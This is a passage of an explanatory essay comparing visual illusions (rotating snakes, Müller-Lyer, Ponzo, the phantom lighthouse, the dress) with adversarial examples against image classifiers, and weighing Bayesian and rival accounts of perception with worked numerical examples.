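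Colour raises a similar difficulty. Popular Science's *How many blue dots do you see?* describes a picture of nine identical blue dots on a purple background, in which the dot a person looks at seems more purple than the rest. The article calls this simultaneous contrast, but all nine dots have the same background, so contrast with it can't explain why that dot looks different. The article's other point seems to explain it better, which is that the cells most sensitive to blue light are almost absent from the very centre of gaze.

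Simultaneous contrast doesn't look much like an attack on a classifier. The filter responds correctly to a real difference in light, and the only error is treating that difference as the brightness of the patch. Rogers sees the effect as a by-product of the processes that normally let people judge the shade of a surface under changing light. The café wall illusion is more like such an attack. Gregory traces it to small wedges that form where light and dark half-tiles meet across the mortar and add up along the row into one long slant. Many small errors in the same direction also add up in the linear classifier that Goodfellow and colleagues described.

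### Motion detectors and the rotating snakes

The wheels in rotating snakes repeat four brightness values in a fixed order: black, dark grey, white, light grey. A standard model of a motion detector compares two neighbouring points, $A$ and $B$, at two moments:

$$M = A_{\text{before}}\,B_{\text{now}} - B_{\text{before}}\,A_{\text{now}}.$$

This has the same form as the quantity that misled the simulated fly. A positive value signals motion from $A$ to $B$.

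Suppose that the wheel appears out of a uniform mid-grey of 50, on a scale from 0 to 100. Both "before" values are then 50, so $M$ is 50 times the difference $B - A$. Let the four patches be 0, 20, 100 and 60. Going round the ring, the differences between neighbours are 20, 80, −40 and −60, which add up to zero, so a perfectly linear array of detectors would signal no rotation. But nerve cells level off when their input is strong. If square roots stand in for that levelling off, and we leave out the common factor, the total is

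$$4.47 + 8.94 - 6.32 - 7.75 = -0.66.$$

The signals no longer cancel, so the array's combined output indicates a rotation that isn't there. The sketch shows only that a false signal must arise. Its direction depends on details such as the distance between the detector's two points.

Vision scientist Michael Bach's page *"Rotating Snakes" with luminance control* describes a 2020 model of this kind, which joins standard motion detectors into arrays with a little non-linearity. Eye movements matter because each jump brings a new piece of the pattern to every part of the retina, so the detectors keep receiving fresh changes. KNKX's *the rotating snakes are all in your mind* (2014) explains that the wheels seem to turn while their edges stay put because vision measures motion separately at coarse and fine scales, and mainly the coarser detectors respond.

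In *Rotating Snakes Illusion*, Atala-Gérard and Bach (2017) measured the illusory rotation by having observers move their eyes beside a wheel that was really turning and adjust its speed until it seemed to stand still. They varied the two greys and found a range of values in which the illusory rotation reversed. The sketch also reverses, giving +0.66 for patches of 0, 40, 100 and 80. It is not fitted to their data, so its reversal may not occur at the same greys.

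This class is arguably the closest to an attack, because a structured input makes ordinary detectors give a false signal and no reasonable interpretation of the scene would have the paper rotating. Bach adds that such sequences of grey rarely occur in nature, so evolution had no need to correct for them. Adversarial patterns are also rare in ordinary photographs, and training on such photographs doesn't protect a network against them.

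### Depth cues and the Ponzo figure

An object's size is roughly its distance multiplied by the angle it covers at the eye. A bar that covers 2 degrees is about 17 cm long at 5 metres and 35 cm long at 10 metres. Gregory argues that the converging lines of the Ponzo figure act as a cue to depth, so vision scales up the upper bar as though it were farther away, even though the texture of the page shows that both bars are flat on it. In support, he reports that the distortion disappears when people see the figure in true depth.

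The main rival to the perspective theory is tilt constancy theory, which attributes the illusion to the way slanted surroundings disturb people's sense of what is upright or level. Briscoe describes a test by William Prinzmetal and colleagues that used three arrangements of two equal vertical lines. In the ordinary Ponzo arrangement, both theories correctly predicted that the right-hand line would look longer. In the second, the perspective theory predicted that the lines would look equal because perspective put them at the same depth, but the left line looked longer. In the third, it predicted that the right line would look longer, but the two looked equal. Tilt constancy theory correctly predicted all three results. Tilting the observers also strengthened the Ponzo illusion but left the Müller-Lyer illusion unchanged, so the two illusions probably don't share a cause.

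If Gregory is right, the Ponzo figure barely resembles an adversarial attack, because the rule that vision applies to the drawing works in almost every real scene. If tilt constancy explains the illusion instead, the resemblance is only slightly stronger, since vision also has good reason to use slanted surroundings as context.

### Rival accounts of the Müller-Lyer figure

Gregory applied the same idea to the Müller-Lyer figure. Fins that point outwards look like the far corner of a room, and fins that point inwards look like the near corner of a building. The visual system therefore makes the "far" line look longer. Some researchers added that people learn this rule from living among buildings with square corners, so people who grow up without such buildings should see a weaker illusion or none.

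In November, Foley (2026) wrote on the design site Creative Bloq, in *This optical illusion has stumped scientists for decades*, that the figure probably doesn't work for the reason people had thought. The article reports on *Is visual perception WEIRD?*, in which Amir and Firestone (2025) reviewed experiments from several fields and re-examined old field data from different societies, without running a new experiment. They concluded that the illusion is almost certainly not a by-product of culture.

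Part of their evidence comes from animals. In one study, guppies learned to swim to the longer of two lines for food. When shown two equal lines with fins, they chose the one that looks longer to people. The fish had grown up in a tank with gravel, plants and transparent walls, and could have seen corners only from the inside, yet they responded to both kinds of fin. Dogs in another study did not show the illusion, although they lived in ordinary British homes. Laser scans of outdoor scenes without buildings contain a bias in the same direction as the illusion, and the explanation of the illusion as sound inference starts from this bias.

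The evidence from altered figures and touch counts more directly against depth scaling. The illusion survives when semicircles replace the fins, and even when the figure is reduced to nine dots in three groups. In a Japanese study, blindfolded people traced raised lines on braille paper with a finger. The line with folded-back fins had to be 30% longer than the other before the two felt equal, compared with 28% by eye. Depth scaling relies on the fins resembling the image that a room's corner projects onto the retina, and a fingertip receives no such image.

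Amir and Firestone don't propose a replacement. They list other theories and note that several mechanisms may produce the same effect, so depth scaling could still contribute to the illusion in the ordinary drawing. One family of theories attributes the illusion to imprecise information about position. *The Muller-Lyer illusion explained and its theoretical importance reconsidered* proposes that this information becomes less precise as it passes through cells that each cover a larger part of the image, so the brain has to use a weighted average. As an invented example, suppose the fins reach 15 mm beyond each end of a 100 mm line, with their midpoints 7.5 mm beyond. If the brain gives the true end a weight of 80% and the fin's midpoint 20%, each end shifts outwards by 1.5 mm, and the line looks 103 mm long. With folded-back fins it looks 97 mm long. The mechanism doesn't need corners, so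 it would also work with dots or when the figure is felt with a fingertip.

Some evidence suggests that the Müller-Lyer illusion is not caused by a blur so early that it affects all later visual processing. In the conference poster *Differences in perceived separation in the Müller-Lyer Illusion are non-functional*, Castillo Rodriguez, DeNavas and colleagues (2026) reported that misjudging the separation between the arrowheads does not change how fast motion between them looks. If the blur had made the ends look farther apart to all later processing, the motion should seem to cover more distance in the same time and so look faster.

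On the averaging account, the fins in the Müller-Lyer illusion are a small, structured addition that biases the viewer's estimate of the line's length, which makes the figure fairly similar to an adversarial attack. On Gregory's account, the fins are a reasonable but misleading cue. How closely this best-known illusion resembles an adversarial example therefore depends on which account is right, and that remains unsettled.

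### Contours without edges

Gregory classes the Kanizsa triangle as a fiction produced by general rules, such as the tendency to see closed shapes and continuous edges. If the sides of the triangle are 100 pixels long and the discs have a radius of 20, the cut edges of the discs supply 40 pixels of each side and the other 60 are blank. The cut edges of neighbouring discs line up exactly. Three separate discs with wedges missing would rarely line up like that by chance, but a white triangle lying on three whole discs would always produce the alignment, so it is reasonable for the visual system to fill in the missing edges.

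The control image has just as much black, so the illusion depends on how the parts are arranged, as an adversarial attack does. But the evidence supports the percept, and of the classes here, this one resembles an attack least.

### Testing the motion class

The ranking so far is by mechanism, with motion detectors first, then the café wall and perhaps the Müller-Lyer figure, then simultaneous contrast, the Ponzo figure and the Kanizsa triangle. Ranking by the size of the change gives a different order. The numbers below are for the same 224 by 224 pixel grey image as before, where an attack limited to 0.01 per pixel has an L2 norm of at most about 2.2.

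| Figure | Change from a control image | Largest pixel change | L2 norm |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Müller-Lyer | Add four fins | 1 | 12.6 |
| Ponzo | Add two lines, each 150 by 2 pixels | 1 | 24 |
| Rotating snakes, filling the image | Change greys from 0.4 and 0.4 to 0.2 and 0.6 | 0.2 | 32 |
| Kanizsa | Turn three discs of radius 20 | 1 | 35 |
| Simultaneous contrast | Darken the background from 0.5 to 0.2 | 0.3 | 66 |

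The control for the snakes uses the same grey twice in each cycle. The sequence is then the same in both directions, so it could not favour one direction of rotation. The snakes need a smaller change to any single pixel than the other illusions do, but that change is still 20 times the attacker's limit.

In the sketch, a much smaller change has little effect on the detectors. Moving the greys by only 0.01, from 40 and 40 to 39 and 41 on the scale from 0 to 100, gives a total of about −0.03 instead of −0.66. If apparent speed followed the total, the wheels would seem to turn at less than a twentieth of their usual speed, which people might not notice. But an attack that stays within the same 0.01 limit can make a classifier switch from one category to an unrelated one.

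The person drawing the wheels can choose only the direction and strength of the error, as with the Müller-Lyer fins. A wheel appears to stop when someone looks straight at it, and most viewers know the whole time that the paper is still.

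## Illusions as sound inference from prior experience

The rotating snakes illusion misleads motion detectors with a pattern that rarely occurs in nature. Many researchers explain other illusions in nearly the opposite way, as sensible but false conclusions that the brain reaches by combining poor evidence with experience of what is usually there.

### From unconscious inference to Bayes' rule

The nineteenth-century German physicist and physiologist Hermann von Helmholtz proposed that people perceive by "unconscious inference". Without the person noticing, the brain uses what it knows about the world to work out what produced an image. Geisler and Kersten (2002) illustrate this inverse problem in *Illusions, perception and Bayes* with an ellipse facing the viewer and a circle slanted away, which can cast exactly the same image on the retina.

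Bayes' rule, a theorem of probability, turns Helmholtz's idea into a calculation. Shin (2026), in *The neural code of perceptual inference*, gives it as

$$P(H \mid E) = \frac{P(E \mid H)\,P(H)}{P(E)}.$$

Here $E$ is the sensory input and $H$ is one possible interpretation of it. The prior, $P(H)$, is how probable that interpretation was before the input arrived. The likelihood, $P(E \mid H)$, is how probable the input would be if the interpretation were true. The rule combines the prior and the likelihood into the posterior, $P(H \mid E)$, which is how probable the interpretation is now. $P(E)$ only scales the posteriors so that they add up to one across all possible interpretations.

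A disc that is pale at the top and fades to dark at the bottom could be a bump lit from above or a dent lit from below. Both would produce the same image, so the likelihoods are equal. People usually see a bump, and if they turn the page upside down they see a dent. The standard explanation is a light-from-above prior, since the sun and most lamps are overhead. If an observer gives light from above a prior probability of 0.8 (an invented number) and considers bumps and dents equally common, the posterior probability of a bump is also 0.8. A prior for faces that stick out would explain the hollow-mask illusion in the same way.

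Other evidence can outweigh a prior. Suppose a shadow elsewhere in the picture is nine times as probable if the light comes from below as from above. The odds of a bump fall from 4:1 to 4:9, a probability of about 31%, and the observer should now see a dent. Purves, Morgenstern and Wojtach (2015) reject the Bayesian account of vision, but in *Perception and Reality* they cite *The human visual system's assumption that light comes from above is weak* (Morgenstern, Murray and Harris, 2011) as an example of people combining assumptions with evidence from the scene at close to the Bayesian optimum.

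### The slow-speed prior

A faint moving pattern looks slower than a bold one moving at the same speed. Weiss, Simoncelli and Adelson (2002), in *Motion illusions as optimal percepts*, explained this and several other errors by assuming that measurements of motion are noisy and that slow motions are more common than fast ones.

Let $m$ be the measured speed and $\sigma$ the standard deviation of the noise, which is larger at low contrast. Let the prior be a bell curve centred on zero with standard deviation $\sigma_p$. The most probable speed $v$ is the one that makes this sum smallest:

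$$\frac{(m-v)^2}{2\sigma^2} + \frac{v^2}{2\sigma_p^2}.$$

The first term penalises speeds far from the measurement, and the second penalises fast speeds. Setting the derivative to zero gives the estimate

$$\hat{v} = m\,\frac{\sigma_p^2}{\sigma_p^2 + \sigma^2}.$$

If the measured speed is 10 and the prior has $\sigma_p = 10$, the estimate at high contrast, with noise of 2, is 10 × 100/104, or about 9.6. At low contrast, with noise of 5, it is 10 × 100/125, or 8. The low-contrast pattern therefore looks about a sixth slower, although the measured speed is the same. For a given measurement, the estimate depends only on the ratio of $\sigma$ to $\sigma_p$, so this model has a single free parameter.

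The same prior resolves the aperture problem. Someone watching a long straight edge move behind a small hole can't see any movement along the edge, because that movement doesn't change the view. If an edge tilted at 45 degrees moves horizontally at 10 units per second, the viewer can detect only its speed at right angles to the edge, about 7.1 units per second. Infinitely many motions would look identical, and the slowest is the one at right angles to the edge, so an observer with a slow-speed prior should see that one.

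A rhombus has edges with two different tilts, so an observer can combine them to find its true motion. People see a fat rhombus that moves horizontally as moving horizontally at any contrast. A thin one looks right at high contrast but seems to move diagonally at low contrast. We can extend the sum above to two edges to see why:

$$\sum_{i=1}^{2} \frac{(\mathbf{n}_i \cdot \mathbf{v} - c_i)^2}{2\sigma^2} + \frac{|\mathbf{v}|^2}{2\sigma_p^2}.$$

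Here $\mathbf{v}$ is the velocity, $\mathbf{n}_i$ is the direction perpendicular to edge $i$, and $c_i$ is the speed measured in that direction. Suppose the long axis of the rhombus leans at 45 degrees, its sides lean 10 degrees to either side of that axis, and it moves horizontally at 10. The two edges then give almost the same information, so the motion along the long axis is poorly determined and the prior shrinks it most. The estimated direction is 13 degrees below horizontal with noise of 2, and 33 degrees below with noise of 5. If the sides instead lean 40 degrees from the axis, the edges constrain the motion well, and the direction is off by only 2 degrees even with noise of 5. This is a simplified version of the model with made-up noise levels, but it reproduces the odd combination that people report.

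*Learning what to expect (in visual perception)* lists the published findings that the model of Weiss and colleagues reproduced qualitatively. They include the aperture problem, the rhombus, and the effects of contrast on the perception of a grating (a pattern of stripes) and on the perceived direction of a moving line. The model also reproduced errors in the perceived direction of plaids, which are two gratings laid over each other. These errors depend on the gratings' contrast, relative tilt and relative speed, and on whether both gratings move to the same side of the plaid's true direction. On average, the model estimated motion in naturalistic stimuli more accurately than a version without the prior.

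Weiss and colleagues explained many separate errors with few assumptions, but they had no direct evidence for the slow-speed prior, the assumption that slow speeds are more common. Geisler and Kersten thought this assumption was probably right, but called the specific curve used for the prior an educated guess. They noted that the quantitative predictions were imperfect and recommended measuring priors in natural scenes.

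### The phantom lighthouse

Kemp, Xu and Cropper (2026), in *A Bayesian Account of the Phantom Lighthouse Illusion*, describe an illusion that can occur when someone stands at night with their back to a lighthouse. The beams sweep overhead but seem to come from another lighthouse far away in front of the viewer. Staff on Lady Elliot Island in Australia report that visitors routinely ask about these lights off the shore. In Kemp's experience, the phantom lighthouse can seem to be tens of kilometres from the real one.

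The prior came from laser scans of 76 outdoor scenes, which recorded the distance to the nearest surface at each angle above the horizon. These distances are longest straight ahead and get shorter higher up. A beam over a dark sea gives almost no information about its distance, so Kemp and colleagues made the likelihood equal for all distances. The estimate is then the average distance in the prior at that angle. This makes the whole beam seem too close, especially its far parts. Something that seems closer than it is also seems to move more slowly as it crosses the view. If the far end seems to move more slowly than the near end, the observer takes the far end to be the source, because a rotating beam moves least near its lamp.

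For a lighthouse 30 metres high, the calculation predicts that the illusion is absent at its foot and begins about 67 metres in front of it. A rival explanation is that people see the beams converge in the image and assume they really converge there. That would produce the illusion at any distance in front of the lighthouse.

Kemp and colleagues tested this in virtual reality. Thirty people judged whether a beam's source was in front of or behind them as a staircase procedure changed their distance from the lighthouse. The illusion began at a median of 75 metres, with a 95% credible interval of 51 to 95 metres for the typical distance. When people adjusted the distance themselves until the beam seemed to sweep horizontally overhead, the median was 112.5 metres. Both results count against the rival explanation. The theory also predicts that a level beam will seem to bend towards the ground,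 and participants had to tilt the beam up by about 10 degrees before it looked level.

The model also predicts that a beam running from side to side at a constant depth will seem to bend towards the observer, but the two methods of measuring this gave opposite results. Kemp and colleagues accept that their model will be in serious trouble if a careful outdoor test finds no such effect.

The prior has no free parameters, so this is a better test than one with a guessed prior. But other choices affect the prediction. Giving the observer a little information about distance moves the predicted starting point to 120 metres, and using a different rule for picking the estimate moves it to 54 metres. The scanner also measured only up to 120 metres, so the prior pulls everything beyond that inside the limit. In the experiment's favour, Kemp and colleagues had preregistered a range of 50 to 100 metres,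 using a prior from artificial scenes.

### MotionNet and the link between contrast and speed

Rideaux and Welchman (2020), in *But Still It Moves*, argue that the slow-speed prior is the wrong explanation for people's errors about the motion of faint patterns. They trained a small neural network, MotionNet, on 64,000 six-frame clips made by sliding patches of 200 photographs at eight speeds in eight directions, with 1,000 clips for each combination. Slow motion was therefore no more common than fast motion, so the network had no reason to learn a slow-speed prior. It still judged faint gratings to be slower than bold ones, and it made the same mistake as people about the thin rhombus.

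Each unit in MotionNet multiplies its inputs by weights and then adds a fixed offset. Lower contrast shrinks the weighted input but not the offset. Suppose a unit for fast motion has a weighted input of 6 and an offset of 0, while a unit for slow motion has a weighted input of 4 and an offset of 1. The fast unit has the higher total, 6 to 5. At a fifth of the contrast, the totals are 1.2 and 1.8, so the slow unit's is higher. In the trained network, the offsets did favour slow speeds.

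The network learned these offsets because neighbouring points in a photograph tend to be similar. A slow-moving patch contains almost the same points in all six frames, while a fast one takes in more varied points. Fast clips therefore have more contrast over all six frames combined, so low contrast is a clue that the motion is slow. The network learned this correlation between speed and contrast even though it was only 0.19 in a sample of 5,000 clips.

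Rideaux and Welchman tested this explanation by changing the training clips. When they reversed the link, so that slow clips had more contrast than fast ones, the new network judged faint patterns to be faster. They also trained one network on twice as many slow clips as fast ones and another on the reverse ratio. Both judged faint patterns to be slower. This is good evidence that a system can acquire the error without a slow-speed prior, but it doesn't show that people acquired it that way.

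Rideaux and Welchman tested eight people to find out whether they rely on a slow-speed prior whenever evidence is poor. In each trial, two gratings appeared for 700 milliseconds on either side of a dot, and participants said which moved faster on average. The standard grating had a contrast of 0.5. The other grating was the same, had a contrast of 0.1, or kept the 0.5 contrast while its speed jittered from frame to frame around an average. The jitter made speed harder to judge without changing the contrast, so if people do rely on the prior, the jittering grating should also have looked slower.

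Rideaux and Welchman found that the low-contrast grating looked slower, but they found no clear bias for the jittering one (p = 0.18). The bias differed significantly between the two conditions (p = 0.008). Answers varied more with jitter than with low contrast, so a slow-speed prior should have had more influence on the jittering grating. With eight participants, the study can't rule out a modest bias from jitter, but the result is hard to explain with the model that Weiss and colleagues proposed.

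Rideaux and Welchman acknowledge that the findings don't rule out Bayesian inference. If faint images tend to move slowly, an observer who takes faintness as a sign of slowness is using sound knowledge about images rather than knowledge about how often things move slowly.

In *Hearing in slow-motion*, Senna, Parise and Ernst (2015) found that people also underestimate the speed of moving sounds when the sounds are unreliable. MotionNet's explanation can't account for this because sounds have no image contrast. Senna and colleagues suggest that the nervous system may have a slow-motion prior that reflects the world in general. A slow-speed prior and a learned link between contrast and speed could both contribute, but the available experiments don't show how much.

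### Percepts that move away from the prior

A prior should pull an estimate towards what is common, but the size-weight illusion seems to do the reverse. When people lift two objects of equal weight, the smaller one feels heavier. Larger things usually weigh more, so a prior should make the larger object feel heavier, and researchers have therefore called the illusion "anti-Bayesian". Vision affects this judgement of weight. *Size, weight, and expectations* reports that the illusion occurs when people can see but not feel the objects' sizes, and even when a visual illusion makes equally sized objects look different in size.

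People tend to misjudge tilts close to vertical or horizontal as further from those directions than they are, although vertical and horizontal are the most common orientations. *A linear perception-action mapping accounts for response range-dependent biases in heading estimation* is about how people judge the direction in which they are moving. People mostly move straight ahead, so a standard Bayesian model predicts errors towards straight ahead, but some experiments find errors away from it, which the model can't account for. The size of these errors also depends on the range of answers that participants can give, so some of the bias may arise when people report what they saw.

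Wei and Stocker showed how a Bayesian observer's estimates can shift away from the most common value. They assumed efficient coding, meaning that the brain has limited resources and represents common values more precisely than rare ones. Suppose, as an invented example, that the brain stores a tilt as the square root of its angle from vertical. Angles near vertical then get more of the scale per degree, and 9 degrees is stored as 3. If noise shifts the code by 1 in either direction with equal probability, a reading of 3 could have come from a code of 2 or 4, which correspond to 4 and 16 degrees. Their average is 10 degrees rather than 9, so the estimate has moved away from vertical, even though vertical is the most common direction.

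*An efficient Bayesian observer model of attractive and repulsive temporal context effects* explains that uncertainty in the stimulus, such as a patch of lines with mixed tilts, strengthens the pull towards the prior. Noise inside the nervous system can push the estimate away from it, because that noise is symmetrical on the brain's scale but lopsided when converted back to degrees. The model therefore predicts the direction of the error from the kind of noise.

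*Weight illusions explained by efficient coding based on correlated natural statistics* proposes that the brain records how far an object's weight departs from the weight expected for its size, with the most precision for small departures. *The Size-Weight Illusion is not anti-Bayesian after all* (Peters, Ma and Shams, 2016) offers a different Bayesian model, in which people first infer which object is denser and then use that to judge weight. *A mass-density model can account for the size-weight illusion* reports that the cause is still disputed. More than one Bayesian model can therefore produce the illusion, which is both reassuring and worrying for the theory.

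### Priors chosen after the fact

In the best-known version of the worry, *Bayesian just-so stories in psychology and neuroscience* (2012), Bowers and Davis complained that researchers can adjust the prior, the likelihood and the penalties for different errors until a model fits whatever people did. If any percept can come out as optimal, calling a percept optimal explains very little.

A prior estimated from perceptual errors can't be independent evidence that the prior explains those errors. Work on the slow-speed prior illustrates the problem. In *Contrast dependency and prior expectations in human speed perception*, Sotiropoulos, Seitz and Seriès (2014) had six people compare the speeds of gratings with contrasts of 3%, 15% and 95%. They then used the answers to estimate each person's prior, with a model that had ten free parameters. Four set the slope of the prior at different speeds,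 four set how noise varied with speed, and two set how it varied with contrast. The estimated priors favoured slow speeds, but one person's was much flatter than another's.

Even with ten parameters, the model didn't capture how the effect of contrast on perceived speed changed as speed increased. The effect weakened between 3% and 15% contrast but strengthened between 15% and 95%, and a single prior can't produce both patterns. A different prior for each contrast might have, but Sotiropoulos and colleagues rejected that idea because they saw no good reason to believe it. They instead added an earlier stage of filters that distorts the measured speed, which raised the share of variance explained from 78% to 85%. Some earlier studies had found that faint patterns look faster than bold ones at high speeds, which a prior that always favours slower speeds can't explain, but Sotiropoulos and colleagues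 saw no significant reversal of this kind.

A Bayesian explanation may only redescribe an illusion, depending on where its prior came from, and for many illusions nobody has measured the prior. This complaint applies much less to the phantom lighthouse, where the prior came from laser scans and the range of distances was registered in advance. It applies only partly to the efficient coding account of weight, which makes specific predictions about how bias and variability should be related.

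### Purves's rival account

Purves and colleagues object to Bayesian models for a different reason: they argue that the inverse problem prevents the brain from learning how probable different illuminations and reflectances are, so it can't have the priors and likelihoods the theory requires. In their "wholly empirical" account, evolution and learning link patterns in images to responses that worked, without the visual system estimating properties of the world. What people see reflects how often each pattern has occurred.

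Purves and colleagues' main example is simultaneous contrast. They sampled photographs of natural scenes for patches with a dark or a light surround, and ranked the light values that occurred in the middle. To use invented figures, a certain grey might be lighter than 80% of the centres found in dark surrounds but only 30% of those in light surrounds. If apparent lightness follows this rank, the grey looks lighter on the dark background, as it does to people. The ranks differ because neighbouring points in natural images tend to have similar light values. They apply similar rankings to colour, angles and motion. They acknowledge that their photographs came from a limited range of places and that they ignored the way animals attend to some things more than others.

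Kemp and colleagues offer a partial answer to the objection about priors. People judge distance quite well in a bright, textured scene when they can use both eyes and move their heads, so they could learn typical distances there and apply them in the dark. Evolution could also supply the prior, which is close to Purves's view. The two approaches also use similar data, since the laser scans in the lighthouse study follow a method that Purves had used with a colleague.

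They differ more on what an illusion is. If vision doesn't estimate the grey of a patch, seeing it as too light isn't a failed estimate. But an observer who says that two identical patches reflect different amounts of light is still wrong.

### What "optimal" implies

Geisler and Kersten's "ideal observer" is a theoretical device that makes the best use of its evidence. It computes the posterior, takes into account the consequences of different errors, and picks the interpretation with the highest expected benefit. Suppose an object is 5 metres away with probability 0.4, and 9, 10 or 11 metres away with probability 0.2 each. The most probable distance is 5 metres. But if errors of up to a metre do no harm, 10 metres is the better answer, because it is close enough 60% of the time. The optimal interpretation therefore depends on the prior, the amount of noise and the consequences of errors.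 Geisler and Kersten add that evolution and learning may settle on a solution that is better than similar ones but not the best possible.

An optimal observer can also be wrong in a predictable way. In the speed example with noise of 5, relying on the measurement alone gives an average squared error of 25. Using the prior reduces this to 20 across all objects. For an object that really moves at speed $v$, however, the average squared error is

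$$(0.2v)^2 + 16,$$

which is more than 25 whenever $v$ is above 15. The prior improves the estimates for about 87% of objects and makes them worse for the fastest 13%. Anyone who wants to mislead this observer can simply show it fast, faint objects.

The fact that an observer's inference is optimal on average is therefore a poor reason to deny that an illusion is adversarial. None of the definitions of an adversarial example depends on whether the observer's policy is good. A network can also have a good policy, in that training minimises its average error over ordinary photographs, and still be easy to attack.

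Optimality matters for whether a better system could have avoided the error. Nobody could work out the distance of a beam over a dark sea from the light alone, so any observer with the same evidence will sometimes be badly wrong. GoogLeNet's error in classifying a panda as a gibbon was avoidable, since people can see from the same pixels that it is a panda. This distinction helps the Bayesian account most when the evidence is poor. It helps much less with the Müller-Lyer figure, where both lines are in plain view, unless the brain is estimating something other than their length on the page.

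With noise of 5, the formula for speed gives an estimate 0.8 times the measurement, so changing the measurement by 0.01 changes the estimate by only 0.008. The prior reduces the effect of small changes, whereas the weights in the classifier described by Goodfellow and colleagues let many of them add up. This is a reason to expect robustness but doesn't prove it, because the formula doesn't specify how much the measurement depends on individual pixels.

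Choices between interpretations are less stable. In the shaded disc example, the odds in favour of a bump were 4 to 1. If a shadow favours light from below by 3.9 to 1, the bump remains slightly more probable, but at 4.1 to 1 the observer sees a dent. A tiny change can therefore flip what even an optimal observer sees, but only if the picture was already close to the decision boundary. Attacks on networks, by contrast, work on almost any photograph.

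## The dress photograph and assumed lighting

When a picture lies close to the boundary between two interpretations, small differences between people can decide what each of them sees. This probably happened in February 2015 with a phone picture of a dress. Cecilia Bleasdale took it in an English shop on a winter afternoon, intending to wear the dress to her daughter's wedding. After a friend of the daughter posted it on Tumblr, people all over the world argued about it. Some saw a white dress with gold lace and others a blue one with black lace, even on the same screen. The real dress is royal blue with black stripes (Jonauskaite et al., 2018).

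### Dividing out the light

Colour constancy is the tendency of objects to look roughly the same colour when the light on them changes. A white shirt looks white in the sun, in bluish open shade and under a yellowish bulb, although it sends different light to the eye each time. The relation $L = I \cdot R$ also holds separately for the red, green and blue parts of the light, so the visual system has to divide each part by an illumination it can only estimate or assume.

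Suppose a patch of the dress's cloth sends the eye 50 units of red light, 55 of green and 75 of blue, and the lace sends 30, 24 and 15 (these numbers are invented). The cloth is then pale blue on the screen and the lace dull brown. The table shows these numbers divided by those of three possible lights.

| Assumed light (red, green, blue) | Share the cloth reflects | Share the lace reflects | The dress would be |
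| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Dim bluish shade (60, 66, 90) | 0.83, 0.83, 0.83 | 0.50, 0.36, 0.17 | White and gold |
| Neutral (100, 100, 100) | 0.50, 0.55, 0.75 | 0.30, 0.24, 0.15 | Pale blue and brown |
| Bright yellowish light (250, 220, 188) | 0.20, 0.25, 0.40 | 0.12, 0.11, 0.08 | Blue and black |

The arithmetic in all three rows is correct. In the first row, the cloth reflects every colour equally and strongly, so it is white. In the last, it reflects little light, and twice as much blue as red. The brightness of the assumed light matters as well as its tint, because the lace comes out black only if the light is strong.

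### What people reported

In *Striking individual differences in color perception uncovered by 'the dress' photograph*, Lafer-Sousa, Hermann and Conway (2015) asked 1,401 people to describe the dress in their own words. Of these, 57% described it as blue and black, 30% as white and gold, and 11% as blue and brown. Lafer-Sousa and colleagues suggested that people who see blue and black assume a warm light, those who see white and gold assume a cool light, and those who see blue and brown assume a neutral light.

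Wallisch (2017), in *Illumination assumptions account for individual differences in the perceptual interpretation*, found nearly the reverse of the split that Lafer-Sousa and colleagues reported. In his online survey of 8,084 people in 2015, 59% said white and gold and 27% blue and black. A second survey of 5,333 people a year later gave 56% and 31%. Part of the gap between the studies may arise because Wallisch asked what people saw when they first saw the picture, and most of those whose percept later changed went from white and gold to blue and black. Image size also matters. Lafer-Sousa and colleagues showed most people a small version, and larger versions drew more white-and-gold answers. In both teams' data, two people picked at random would give the same answer only about 43% of the time.

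It is less certain whether people fall into separate groups. Gegenfurtner, Bloj and Toscani (2015), in *The many colours of 'the dress'*, had 15 observers at a calibrated screen adjust a disc until it matched the cloth, and then the lace. The matches formed a continuum. The white-and-gold observers chose lighter colours than the blue-and-black ones, with no reliable difference in hue, so Gegenfurtner and colleagues think people actually disagree about whether the dress is light blue or dark blue. But only five of the 15 saw blue and black, too few to reveal clusters. The colour matches that Lafer-Sousa and colleagues collected clustered around three peaks, and those made by the 53 people they tested in the laboratory differed in hue as well as lightness. In a fuller analysis, Lafer-Sousa and Conway (2017), in *#TheDress*, again found categories, with blue-and-brown as a transition between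 white-and-gold and blue-and-black.

### Why this photograph

Daylight varies between yellowish and bluish over the day. The colours of the cloth and the lace both lie close to this yellow-blue line, so a change in the light would alter the picture in the same way as a change in the dye. Gegenfurtner and colleagues tested this by rotating the photograph's colours by 90 degrees around the colour circle. None of their observers then called the dress white; they called it pink or red. Turning the picture grey also ended the disagreement, and everyone called the cloth light grey or silver.

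Swapping the blue and yellow in the dress photograph removes most of the disagreement about its colour. Winkler, Spillmann and colleagues (2015), in *Asymmetries in blue-yellow color perception and in the color of 'the dress'*, asked 87 students about the colour of the lighter stripes, and 45% said white and 44% blue. When blue and yellow were swapped, 94% said yellow or gold and nobody said white. In a second sample of 80 people, many still called the original stripes white when Winkler and colleagues tripled the strength of the colour. They think people tend to attribute a bluish tint to the light and a yellowish tint to the object, because shadows and light from the sky are usually bluish.

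The colours alone are not enough to explain the disagreement, though. Hesslinger and Carbon (2016), in *#TheDress*, tested 24 people from each camp and found that the two groups saw more similar colours when the picture was scrambled, which removes much of the information about lighting. Clear information about lighting also reduces the disagreement. Lafer-Sousa and colleagues pasted the identical dress onto a model in two scenes, one with warm light and one with cool. Most people saw blue and black in the warm scene and white and gold in the cool one, whichever colours they had seen in the original.

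Such photographs are rare because most pictures contain plenty of evidence about the light. Suppose one viewer assigns a prior probability of 55% to the dress being in bluish shade, and another assigns 45%. If the photograph gives no evidence either way, the first viewer sees white and the second sees blue. If the evidence favours shade by 20 to 1, the posterior probabilities are 96% and 94%, and both see white. People can therefore have different assumptions about lighting and never notice.

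### Do the two camps assume different lights?

In *The most reasonable explanation of "the dress"*, Witzel, Racey and O'Regan (2017) asked 31 observers to adjust a disc to match the cloth, the lace and, separately, the light they thought was falling on the dress. Observers who chose a bluer light tended to have seen the dress as whiter and yellower. The correlation was −0.39, and −0.72 after outliers were removed using a statistical test.

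The causation behind that correlation could run the other way, because someone who sees a white dress in a picture full of pale blue may conclude that the light is blue. In a second experiment, Witzel and colleagues therefore suggested one lighting or the other before people saw the photograph, and found that this could influence the colours people reported. Together with the results from the pasted scenes, this is good evidence that assumptions about light affect the colours people see.

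Toscani, Gegenfurtner and Doerschner, in *Differences in illumination estimation in #thedress*, found that white-and-gold and blue-and-black viewers disagreed about the colour of the light in the foreground, where the dress is, but not in the background. In Martinovic (2019), *Dressing Up for a BBQ on a Blurry Street*, white-and-gold viewers were more likely to say that the light came from behind the dress, which would leave its front in shade. Many participants were also wrong about what else the photograph showed.

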